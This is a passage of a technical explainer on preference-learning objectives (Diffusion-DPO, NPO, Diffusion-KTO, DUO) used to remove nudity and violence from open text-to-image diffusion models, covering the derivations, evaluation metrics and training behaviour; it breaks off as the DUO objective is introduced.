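# Preference-optimization objectives for removing unsafe content from image generators

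## What does it mean to remove unsafe content by preference learning?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Preference learning removes unsafe content from the generator by changing its weights (the numbers it computes with). It trains the network on pairs of images, each with a safe, preferred image $x^+$ and an unsafe, dispreferred image $x^-$, until the network is more likely to produce the safe one. "Unsafe" mostly means nudity and violence, though some datasets add hate, harassment, self-harm and illegal activity. The training has two competing goals, which are to stop the model from producing such images however a user words the request and to keep it drawing everything else as well as before.

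Preference learning came to image generators from language models, whose developers collect judgments about which of two answers is better and tune the model toward the better one. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion 3, whose developers used preference training to bring its pictures closer to what people like. Removing unsafe content is a narrower task, and in one respect an easier one, because a researcher who generates one picture to be unsafe and another to be harmless doesn't need raters to judge which is safe.

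### Why developers change the weights

Most of this work concerns Stable Diffusion, a generator whose weights anyone can download. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022) attribute its unsafe output to its training data, more than 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs from the web. The dataset's creators had flagged potentially inappropriate images, but Stable Diffusion's developers left them in. The model can produce unsafe images even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. When Schramowski and colleagues prompted it with only a country's name and the word "body", a detector found explicit nudity in about 35% of the images on average across 50 countries, and in over 75% for Japan. They also collected 4,703 prompts written by real users, many of them seemingly harmless, into a benchmark called I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which later studies often use.

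The obvious remedies are to filter the prompts or finished images, or to clean the training data. The first Stable Diffusion came with a classifier that withheld images it flagged. A filter can work while a company runs the model on its own servers, though it also blocks some harmless images, as Park, Yun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models*. Once the code and weights are public, a user can switch it off. Cleaning the training data takes a lot of computation, because the model has to be trained on the filtered data, which took the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, ran the I2P prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0: version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

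Editing the weights of a finished model takes far less compute. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AlignGuard*, needed about two hours on a single GPU to train Stable Diffusion against one category of harm. The edit is also stored in the weights, so there is no separate component for a user to leave out. But users may still be able to get around it. Park and colleagues used several different attacks to recover unsafe images from models edited with a kind of erasure that Gandikota and colleagues had claimed nobody could circumvent, even with access to the weights.

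### From noise to a picture

These generators are diffusion models. During training, real images are corrupted with noise and a network learns to undo the corruption. Generation then starts from noise alone. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that several mathematical descriptions of this procedure are equivalent. The relevant one here is that the network predicts the noise.

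A single training step takes an image $x_0$ and its caption $c$, picks a noise level $t$ at random, draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, and mixes image and noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ runs from an almost clean picture to almost pure static. The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and $c$ and outputs a guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Its loss is the noise-prediction error, the squared difference between the true noise and the guess:

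$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

An optimizer adjusts the weights to reduce this loss, and the step repeats with another image. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, which saves computation and doesn't affect the argument.

Preference training also uses the noise-prediction error. It requires the probability a model assigns to a given image, which can't be computed exactly for a diffusion model because that would mean adding up every possible path from noise to the image. Preference losses for diffusion models use the error as a substitute, since a low error on an image roughly corresponds to a high probability.

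To generate an image, the sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise that remains, and the sampler subtracts part of that estimate. The coarse layout forms before the fine detail.

A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers bring those vectors to the image as it is generated. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) describes this mechanism in terms of two matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn each word vector into a key and a value. The network matches each region of the unfinished image against the keys, and the better the match, the more of that word's value goes into the region. Other layers don't receive the text directly. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* mapped what each kind of layer contributed to two similar pictures of a car, made from different prompts. Cross-attention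 contributed car features when the prompt included the word "car", while self-attention, which relates parts of the image to one another, contributed them whether or not it did. So a model's information about how something looks is stored partly outside the cross-attention layers.

Guidance strengthens the prompt's hold. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference:

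$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+s\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)]$$

If some entry of the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a guidance scale $s$ of 7 gives $0.2 + 7 \times (0.3 - 0.2) = 0.9$. A negative prompt uses the same calculation in reverse. The user names something to avoid, and the sampler pushes each prediction away from the one those words would produce. *Safe Latent Diffusion* extends this with a fixed list of unsafe concepts and a rule for pushing only where the image is heading toward them. It needs no training, but because it is applied at generation time, anyone running the weights can leave it out, as they can a filter.

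Most of the methods that change the weights use LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a network multiplies its input $x$ by a large matrix $W$. LoRA freezes $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the output becomes $Wx+BAx$, and training adjusts only $A$ and $B$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 4 (the width of the thin matrices), this reduces the trainable numbers from a million to 8,000. Developers can keep the result as a small separate file, called an adapter, or merge it permanently into $W$. Liu and colleagues recommend merging it for a public release, since a separate adapter is as easy to omit as a filter.

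### Erasing a concept through its name

Prompt-based erasers, which change how the model responds to the words for a concept, are the earlier way to edit the weights and still the usual baseline. Three of them come up repeatedly. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), the method of *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, uses a frozen copy of the model to make one prediction with the word "nudity" and one with no prompt. It then trains the edited model so that its prediction for "nudity" matches the no-prompt prediction minus the difference between the two, which in effect builds a negative prompt into the weights. UCE (unified concept editing) needs no training. It solves directly for new matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ that give "nudity" the keys and values of an empty prompt while keeping the output for a list of other concepts steady, which takes less than a minute. *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule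 Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents SPM, a rank-one adapter that acts more strongly at generation time the more closely the user's prompt matches the concept's name. All three methods target a concept by its name, on the assumption that everything the model has learned about the concept can be reached that way.

Park and colleagues dispute this assumption. They argue that a concept can be phrased in too many ways. Removing "nudity" and "naked" may leave "erotic" and "sexual", along with phrasings nobody has thought of. In their view, an erased model behaves as though it could not understand the request but keeps its visual knowledge. That is a fair description of UCE, which edits only the text pathway, but it fits ESD less well. ESD has a variant for nudity, ESD-u, that tunes the layers outside cross-attention because nudity appears under prompts that never mention it. The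 training signal for ESD-u still comes from the concept's name, however, and whether that is enough is an empirical question.

### Forgetting from pictures, and why one picture is not enough

Image-based unlearning trains on the unsafe images themselves. Its crudest form would raise the model's noise-prediction error on an unsafe image, making that image less likely under any prompt. Park and colleagues illustrate the problem using an unsafe photograph of a woman in a forest. Raising the error on the whole image doesn't separate the nudity from the woman, the trees, the daylight or the general look of a photograph, so the model would also get worse at generating women and forests.

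Much of the ambiguity goes away if the model also sees a safe version of the image, with the same woman in the same forest, but dressed. The model should keep what the two images share and unlearn what differs. When it trains toward the safe image $x^+$ and away from the unsafe image $x^-$ at once, the effects of the shared features roughly cancel. The loss measures every change relative to a frozen copy of the original generator, called the reference model. This is the basic idea of direct unlearning optimization (DUO), Park and colleagues' method, and of AlignGuard, which applies it to one category of harm at a time and merges the results.

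The safe picture in each pair should match the unsafe one in everything except the unsafe content. If the unsafe picture is set in a forest and the safe one shows a different woman on a beach, the pair also trains the model to remove forests. A pair can protect only the harmless content that appears in it, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still get worse at generating harmless things that look very much like the unsafe ones.

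### How researchers measure the result

Two automatic detectors and five scores provide most of the measurements. Several of them use CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared space where matching ones lie close together.

| Measure | What it is | Better |
|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Detector that finds and labels body parts in an image | – |
| Q16 | Classifier that compares an image's CLIP representation with fixed representations of safe and unsafe content | – |
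| Defense success rate | Share of attack prompts for which a detector finds no unsafe content in the output | Higher |
| Inappropriate probability (IP) | Share of outputs for unsafe prompts that classifiers, usually Q16 and NudeNet, flag | Lower |
| FID (Fréchet inception distance) | Distance between the overall feature statistics of generated and real images | Lower |
| CLIPScore | Closeness of an image to its prompt in CLIP's space | Higher |
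| LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) | Perceptual difference between two images, here from the original and the edited model with the same prompt and starting noise | Lower |

A NudeNet figure depends heavily on which labels the researchers chose to count. Park and colleagues call an image nude if the detector reports any of four exposed body parts: female breasts, female genitals, male genitals or anus. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) also counts feet, bellies and armpits, which account for 342 of the 646 detections it lists for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P. A large fall in such a total may partly reflect fewer detections of those three parts. The figure also depends on the confidence cut-off, which *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) sets at 0.6. *Selective Amnesia* (2023) checked NudeNet's output by hand and found that the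 detector tends to get gender wrong, and it can also count several instances of one body part in a single image.

NudeNet does not detect violence. To detect it, Park and colleagues prompt GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model that can read images, with a yes-or-no question. But their question is much broader than violence and covers anything that might be offensive, insulting, threatening or a cause of anxiety. Q16 is similarly broad. Liu and colleagues use it to detect harm in general, alongside NudeNet for nudity.

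IP inherits the errors of both detectors, including false alarms. Liu and colleagues measured an IP of 0.06 on ordinary captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, so IP probably can't show further improvement once a safety method reaches about 0.06. IP figures from different papers also aren't directly comparable. On I2P, the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 48.9% in *SafeDiffusion-R1*, which uses Q16 alone, while the nearly identical version 1.5 scores 0.36 in the AlignGuard experiments, which use both detectors. Adding a detector should raise the score, so the lower figure suggests that IP depends heavily on settings that papers seldom report.

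The defense success rate has a different limitation. It measures how often a detector finds no unsafe content, so a ruined image counts as a success. Park and colleagues report that Concept Inversion, an attack that needs access to the model's weights, completely corrupted DUO's output. Perhaps those images should count as successes for safety, but a high rate doesn't show that the user got a usable picture of a clothed person instead.

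The remaining three scores measure utility, or how well the model still handles ordinary, safe prompts. FID compares whole collections of images without using the prompts. It also depends on the size of the collection. The unedited model scores 13.52 on 30,000 COCO captions in Park and colleagues' tests and 69.77 on 3,000 in Liu and colleagues', a gap that has little to do with picture quality. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, but only coarsely. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that a model can still score well on both while getting objects, counts, attributes and relations wrong, such as drawing three dogs for a prompt that specifies two.

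LPIPS is the most sensitive of the three and the hardest to interpret, because it registers any change to an image, whether or not the change makes the image worse. In the UCE experiments, removing 100 artists' styles raised LPIPS on ordinary prompts to 0.30, while FID rose only from 14.49 to 15.09 and CLIPScore fell only from 31.32 to 30.08. By those two measures, the model was producing different images of about the same quality. Removing 500 artists' styles did damage the model, raising FID to 72.40 and lowering CLIPScore to 21.06.

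### A short chronology

Wallace and colleagues published Diffusion-DPO in November 2023. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method for language models, to diffusion models so that they produce images people like better. DUO followed in July 2024, and Park and colleagues describe it as the first use of preference optimization for unlearning. SafetyDPO appeared in December 2024, and its developers have since renamed it AlignGuard. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, a May 2026 survey by Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, lists safety-oriented DPO variants as a separate family. Two related methods from the same month, *SafeDiffusion-R1* and *FlowErase-RL*, train on reward scores.

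## How does a preference between two images become a training loss?

The derivation of the Diffusion-DPO loss starts from a statistical model of how people choose between two things and ends with a formula that needs only four noise-prediction errors. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derived the first half for language models. Wallace and colleagues derived the second half for diffusion models, and Park and colleagues write out both halves for unlearning. The first half is exact if its assumptions hold, but the second relies on approximations.

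### From a choice to a reward

Suppose every image $x$ has a hidden score $r(x)$, its reward. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives the probability that someone picks $x^+$ over $x^-$:

$$p(x^+\succ x^-)=\frac{e^{r(x^+)}}{e^{r(x^+)}+e^{r(x^-)}}=\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, because only the gap counts. (All these quantities also depend on the prompt, which most of the formulas here leave out.)

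To estimate rewards from recorded choices, a researcher minimizes $-\log\sigma(r(x^+)-r(x^-))$, averaged over the pairs, where $x^+$ is the chosen image and $x^-$ is the rejected one. This loss is about 0.69 when the gap between the two rewards is zero, and it approaches zero as the gap grows. On questions of taste, disagreement between raters keeps the best-fitting gap finite. For example, the gap is 1 if 73% of raters choose the same image. In safety pairs, the safe image usually wins every time, so widening the gap always lowers the loss and no finite gap fits best. This affects what $\beta$ can do later.

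### From a reward to a loss

The older way to use such rewards is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train one network to predict the reward, then adjust the generator to score well on it without straying far from where it started:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model $p_\theta$ from the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, weighted by $\beta$. The divergence is the average, over images that $p_\theta$ generates, of the logarithm of the ratio of each image's probability under $p_\theta$ to its probability under $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty keeps the generator in the range where the reward predictor is accurate and stops the output from collapsing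 onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has a closed-form solution:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\|p^*)+\beta\log Z$. Training can't change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when $p_\theta = p^*$.

Suppose a generator can produce only two images, one safe and one unsafe, each with probability 50%. The safe image has a reward of 1 and the unsafe one a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, the solution produces the safe image 73% of the time. This rises to 88% with $\beta=0.5$ and falls to 62% with $\beta=2$, because a larger $\beta$ keeps the solution closer to the original 50%.

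For a real generator, nobody can compute $Z$, which sums over every possible image. Rafailov and colleagues get around this by solving the equation for the reward instead:

$$r(x)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}+\beta\log Z$$

The reward is now a log-ratio, which measures how much likelier the image is under the ideal model than under the reference model. $Z$ is the same for both images in a pair because they share a prompt, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model. Putting the model in training, $p_\theta$, in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

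$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)}\right)\right]$$

Training becomes a yes-or-no classification problem in which the generator's own probabilities serve as the reward, so it no longer needs a separate reward network or reinforcement learning.

According to *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (2025), DPO also assumes that the preference pairs resemble what the model currently generates, and training on an outside dataset breaks this assumption. Images the model generated itself should come closer to meeting it, at least at the start of training.

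### Replacing the likelihood of an image

A language model can compute the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words. A diffusion model has no equivalent shortcut. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* that it would have to sum over every path of noisier versions, $x_T,\dots,x_1$, that could end at the image $x_0$. The probabilities of the preferred and rejected images, $p_\theta(x^+)$ and $p_\theta(x^-)$, therefore have to be removed from the loss.

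**Whole paths.** Diffusion-DPO gives a reward to each complete denoising path, or trajectory, and defines the reward of an image as the average over the paths that end there. The KL penalty then compares the two models' distributions over paths. This is a stricter penalty than the original, since two models can produce the same images by different routes. The same algebra as before leads to a DPO loss with path probabilities in it:

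$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^+_{0:T})}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-_{0:T})}\right]\right)\right]$$

The probability of one path is easy to compute because it is the product of the probabilities of its denoising steps. But the formula still has an average over paths inside the logarithm.

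The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex (it curves upward), so by **Jensen's inequality** its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. If two paths give 0 and 4, their average is 2, and $-\log\sigma(2)$ is 0.13. Applying the function to each value first gives 0.69 and 0.02, which average 0.36. Moving the average outside the logarithm thus gives an upper bound on the loss. Training lowers this bound, which can be well above the loss.

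The remaining average is over the paths by which the trained model would have arrived at the given image, and no practical method samples those paths directly. Diffusion-DPO instead uses the forward process, which adds noise to the finished image. Park and colleagues describe this substitution as an approximation, and it means the formula is no longer strictly an upper bound on the original loss. The approximation is probably least accurate for the unsafe image late in training, because by then the model has learned to avoid producing that image, and the paths that still lead to it may look little like ordinary noising.

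The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum over $T$ denoising steps, which equals $T$ times the average over a randomly chosen step. Jensen's inequality allows this average to move outside the logarithm in the loss too, so each training update needs only one noise level $t$ rather than a full path.

Noise-prediction errors can replace probabilities in the loss because the distributions being compared are Gaussian. Each denoising step draws from a Gaussian whose centre depends on the predicted noise, and the corresponding step of the forward process, traced backward from the known image, is also Gaussian. When two Gaussians have the same spread, the KL divergence between them is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. Here that squared distance reduces to the squared noise-prediction error, multiplied by a weight $\omega$ that depends on the noise level. Park and colleagues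 then treat $\omega$ as a constant, as is common when training diffusion models, and absorb it and $T$ into $\beta$.

The result compares the trained model's error with the reference model's error on the same noised image:

$$\Delta=\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2-\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2$$

$$L_{\mathrm{Diffusion\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta^+-\Delta^-]\big)\big]$$

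$\Delta^+$ is this difference for the safe image and $\Delta^-$ is the difference for the unsafe one. A negative $\Delta$ means the trained model predicts the noise better than the reference model. The minus sign in front of $\beta$ turns that lower error into a higher score. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which uses the same loss, describes the denoising objective as a proxy for preference likelihoods.

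One training update takes a pair of images, picks a noise level, adds noise to both, and runs the trained and reference models on each, which gives the four errors. Only the trained model's weights change. *Personalized Safety Alignment* draws a separate noise sample for each image, while *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses one sample for both. Shared noise seems better for closely matched pairs because it leaves fewer accidental differences between the two errors.

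### A sign to watch in the DUO paper

The loss formula printed in Park and colleagues' paper has a plus sign in front of the reference model's error on the unsafe image, but their derivation and the sentence explaining the formula both imply a minus. Fu and colleagues use a minus there, as does *ColorFLUX* (2026), a paper on colorizing old photographs. The plus may come from multiplying out the brackets. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) writes the loss without the inner brackets, and in that form a plus is correct.

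The plus sign would add twice $\beta$ times the reference error to the number inside the sigmoid. If the reference error were 0.1 and $\beta$ were 500, that would add 100, and the loss would be almost zero before training began, so the model would learn next to nothing. Since DUO does change the model, the plus sign is almost certainly a printing error.

### What β does during training

At the start the trained model is a copy of the reference model, so $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$ are both zero and the sigmoid equals 0.5. Suppose that after some training $\Delta^+=-0.002$ and $\Delta^-=+0.006$. The model has become slightly better at denoising the safe image and rather worse at denoising the unsafe one. With $\beta=500$, the number inside the sigmoid is

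$$-500\times(-0.002-0.006)=4,$$

and $\sigma(4)=0.982$.

How hard the next update pushes depends on the slope of the loss, $\beta(1-\sigma)$. This slope multiplies the gradient that lowers the safe image's error and raises the unsafe image's error. With $\beta=500$ it starts at $500\times0.5=250$ and has now fallen to $500\times0.018$, or about 9. The same change in the model has a very different effect at other settings:

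| β | Slope at the start | Sigmoid after the change | Slope after the change | Share of slope left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.520 | 4.8 | 96% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.690 | 31 | 62% |
| 500 | 250 | 0.982 | 9 | 4% |

With $\beta=500$ and a gap of 0.008 between $\Delta^-$ and $\Delta^+$, the training signal for this pair is almost gone. With $\beta=100$, most of the signal remains, and the gap would have to grow to 0.04 for it to fade as much. A larger $\beta$ makes the loss steeper at first but stops the change sooner. This is why descriptions of $\beta$ can seem to conflict. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes it as the overall strength of the preference optimization, which fits the initial slope. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a larger value as a stronger incentive to stay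 near the reference model, which fits where training ends up.

When Park and colleagues raise $\beta$, they divide the learning rate by the same factor to compensate for the larger initial gradients. This may overcorrect, because their optimizer, Adam, already cancels most of the effect of multiplying every gradient by a constant. The runs with a larger $\beta$ therefore probably took smaller steps from the start as well.

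When $\beta$ is close to zero, the sigmoid stays near 0.5 however far the model moves, and the loss is approximately

$$\log 2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\Delta^+-\Delta^-).$$

When $\beta$ is near zero, the loss is nearly a straight line, so its slope doesn't shrink as the model learns to tell the safe image from the unsafe one. Training keeps performing gradient descent on the safe image's error and gradient ascent on the unsafe image's error long after the model has learned the difference. Park and colleagues found that this setting somewhat degraded the images and changed the pictures for unrelated concepts. Rafailov and colleagues had seen a similar problem in language models, which could degenerate without the weighting that makes the slope shrink.

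Even a large $\beta$ doesn't firmly limit how far the model moves. The slope of the loss shrinks but never reaches zero, and with safety pairs no finite gap minimizes the loss, so the length of training also matters. The original KL penalty covered everything the model might generate, but the final loss compares the two models only on noised versions of the training pairs. It therefore doesn't directly check what happens to unrelated content, such as a picture of a bicycle. Park and colleagues found this built-in restraint insufficient and added a separate term to preserve the model's output.

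Values of $\beta$ from different papers aren't directly comparable. *ColorFLUX* puts $\beta/2$ in the loss where Park and colleagues put $\beta$, and Fu and colleagues include the same factor of one half in their errors. Jiang and colleagues keep $T$ and the weight $\omega$ separate from $\beta$, which changes the scale much more. If $T$ is 1,000, a $\beta$ of 0.5 in their formula is equivalent to 500 in a formula that includes $T$ in $\beta$. The scale also depends on whether the code sums or averages the squared errors over the entries of the compressed image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 entries for a standard picture. The small numbers in the worked example correspond to an average.

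### Dropping the safe image

Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the examples that a model should forget. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, developed it for language models by taking the DPO loss and deleting the preferred answer:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)}\right)\right]$$

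The obvious alternative is gradient ascent, which simply makes the unwanted example less likely at every step. Zhang and colleagues show that NPO turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero. For any larger $\beta$, its gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$W=\frac{2\,p_\theta(x^-)^\beta}{p_\theta(x^-)^\beta+p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^-)^\beta}.$$

The weight NPO gives an example starts at 1. With $\beta=1$, it falls to 0.67 when the example is half as likely as it was at the start, and to 0.18 when it is a tenth as likely. In a simple logistic-regression setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient ascent moves the model away from its starting point in proportion to the number of steps, while NPO moves it only in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

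They also tested gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model has to forget the biographies of invented authors. Gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general usefulness and left it producing gibberish. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with a loss on the data to be kept achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving the model's usefulness. These results support the fading weight, which Diffusion-DPO also has, but they don't show that image models can do without the preferred example. Without a matching safe picture, the loss on retained data would have to protect all the harmless content.

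In the TOFU experiments, some of the DPO baselines used "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and those models tended to give it to common-sense questions as well. An image generator whose preferred examples are all the same kind of safe picture might similarly produce that kind of picture for unrelated prompts.

### Doing without pairs

Li and colleagues' method, Diffusion-KTO, uses both good and bad images without pairing them, labeling each one desirable or undesirable. The method takes the log-ratio for one denoising step, subtracts a reference point that reflects how far the model has moved on unrelated examples, and reverses the sign if the image is undesirable. A utility function then converts the result into the quantity that training maximizes. This approach draws on Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.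 Of the utility functions Li and colleagues tried, the sigmoid worked best.

The Diffusion-KTO model is Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 237,530 desirable and 690,538 undesirable images, obtained by splitting up the pairs in Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of user preferences. ImageReward, a model that predicts human ratings, scored the Diffusion-KTO image above the Diffusion-DPO one for 78.4% of test prompts. HPS v2, another such model, did so for only 51.6%, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on the scoring model.

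For unlearning, Diffusion-KTO could let a developer use any collection of unsafe images without making a safe counterpart for each. But without pairs, the shared background no longer cancels out. Diffusion-DPO also updates the model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order, whereas Diffusion-KTO's sigmoid utility makes the update strongest near the reference point and weaker in both directions. An unsafe image that has become much more likely than before therefore gets little correction under Diffusion-KTO.

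Jiang and colleagues describe Diffusion-NPO (2025) as a way to strengthen guidance during generation by modeling negative preferences. Despite its similar name, it is not a diffusion version of Zhang and colleagues' unlearning method.

### When both images get worse

The loss depends only on the gap between $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$. It falls if the safe image's error goes down, but it also falls if both errors go up and the unsafe image's rises faster. When Fu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on Pick-a-Pic, the gap widened as intended, but the errors on both the preferred and the dispreferred images tended to increase. With longer training, the pictures developed oversaturated colours and texture artifacts.

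They explain this through the gradients. Let $a$ be the gradient of the preferred image's error with respect to the weights and $b$ the gradient for the dispreferred image. A small update of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta(a-b)$, which changes the preferred image's error by approximately

$$-\eta\,(\lVert a\rVert^2-a\cdot b).$$

If $a\cdot b$ is larger than $\lVert a\rVert^2$, the preferred image's error rises. With $a=(1,0)$ and $b=(2,1)$, for example, it rises by $\eta$ and the dispreferred image's error rises by $3\eta$. The loss falls even though the model has become worse on both images.

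Fu and colleagues' remedy multiplies $b$ by a factor $\lambda$ of at most $\lVert a\rVert^2/(a\cdot b)$ whenever $a\cdot b$ is positive. In the example, this limit is 0.5, which keeps the preferred image's error steady while the other image's error still rises. Computing the full gradients at every step takes a lot of computation, so they estimate the limit from the model's outputs and reduce it by a safety margin. This adds about one second to a training step of 183 seconds. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the remedy raised the average ImageReward score from 0.17 to 0.62.

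Training on the preferred images alone, a simpler baseline, complicates that result. It scored 0.66 and beat plain Diffusion-DPO on all five automatic measures that Fu and colleagues report. On SDXL, a larger model, the same training made all five measures worse. So how much the dispreferred images contribute seems to depend on the model and on the relative quality of the preferred images.

These experiments used pairs that reflect human taste, so it isn't obvious how the findings apply to safe and unsafe pairs. Closely matched pictures should produce similar gradients, which lets the woman and the forest cancel. But this also makes $a\cdot b$ positive and close to $\lVert a\rVert^2$, so a small difference can determine whether the safe image's error rises or falls. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models, that DPO can lower the probability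 of the preferred answer when the two answers are alike. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* uses the term "probability displacement" for the wider pattern in which both probabilities head toward zero.

If both images become less likely, the model has to produce something else, and the loss doesn't determine whether that is another harmless image or a ruined one.

Fu and colleagues' remedy might need changes to suit unlearning. Their safety margin for Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 cuts the limit on $\lambda$ to a tenth of its value. For a closely matched pair, that would leave only about a tenth of the push away from the unsafe image. The features shared by the two images would no longer cancel, and training would become mostly ordinary fine-tuning on safe images. That should harm image quality less, but it would probably remove less unsafe content.

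*Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) argues that Diffusion-DPO approximately minimizes a forward KL divergence, which averages over the ideal model's outputs. This divergence is large when the trained model misses something the ideal model generates. It is much less sensitive to leftover probability on images the ideal model would almost never generate, which for a safety method are the unsafe ones. The argument is theoretical and doesn't measure how much unsafe content remains in practice.

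Jiang and colleagues show the overfitting in a tiny diffusion model trained on points from eight clusters in a plane. They labelled half the clusters good and half bad, then fine-tuned the model with Diffusion-DPO. The model's output departed from the ideal distribution, and with longer training it collapsed onto only part of that distribution. They suggest stopping the fine-tuning early and amplifying its effect during generation by exaggerating the difference between the fine-tuned model's prediction and the original's. In their tests on ordinary preferences, this improved reward scores, FID and diversity together. For a publicly released model, the method has the same weakness as a negative prompt, because users can turn the amplification off.

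## How does direct unlearning optimization work?

Direct unlearning optimization (DUO) uses the Diffusion-DPO loss, but restricts which parts of the network may change and penalizes the model for changing its output when the input is pure noise. Park and colleagues, most of them at the South Korean internet company NAVER, presented the method at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024.

Diffusion-DPO was designed for pairs in which the dispreferred image is merely less pleasing, whereas DUO uses pairs in which the dispreferred image should never be produced. According to *Putting a stop to dangerous imagination* (2025), NAVER Cloud's own account of the method, a model that consistently prefers the safe image has in effect forgotten how to make the unsafe one. This is only approximately true, because a generator that favours the safe image 98 times in 100 still makes the unsafe one twice.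 How well the method works therefore depends on how far training pushes the preference and on what else changes during training.

### One training update

Park and colleagues start from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and train a LoRA adapter of rank 32. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that means 64,000 trainable numbers. Each update has three steps:

1. Take an unsafe image and its safe counterpart, which Park and colleagues make by editing the unsafe one, and compute the Diffusion-DPO loss on the noised pair.
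2. Draw an input $x_T$ that is nothing but Gaussian noise, run both models on it, and take the squared difference between their predictions.
3. Multiply that difference by a constant $\lambda$, add it to the preference loss, and adjust the adapter to reduce the total.

The full objective is

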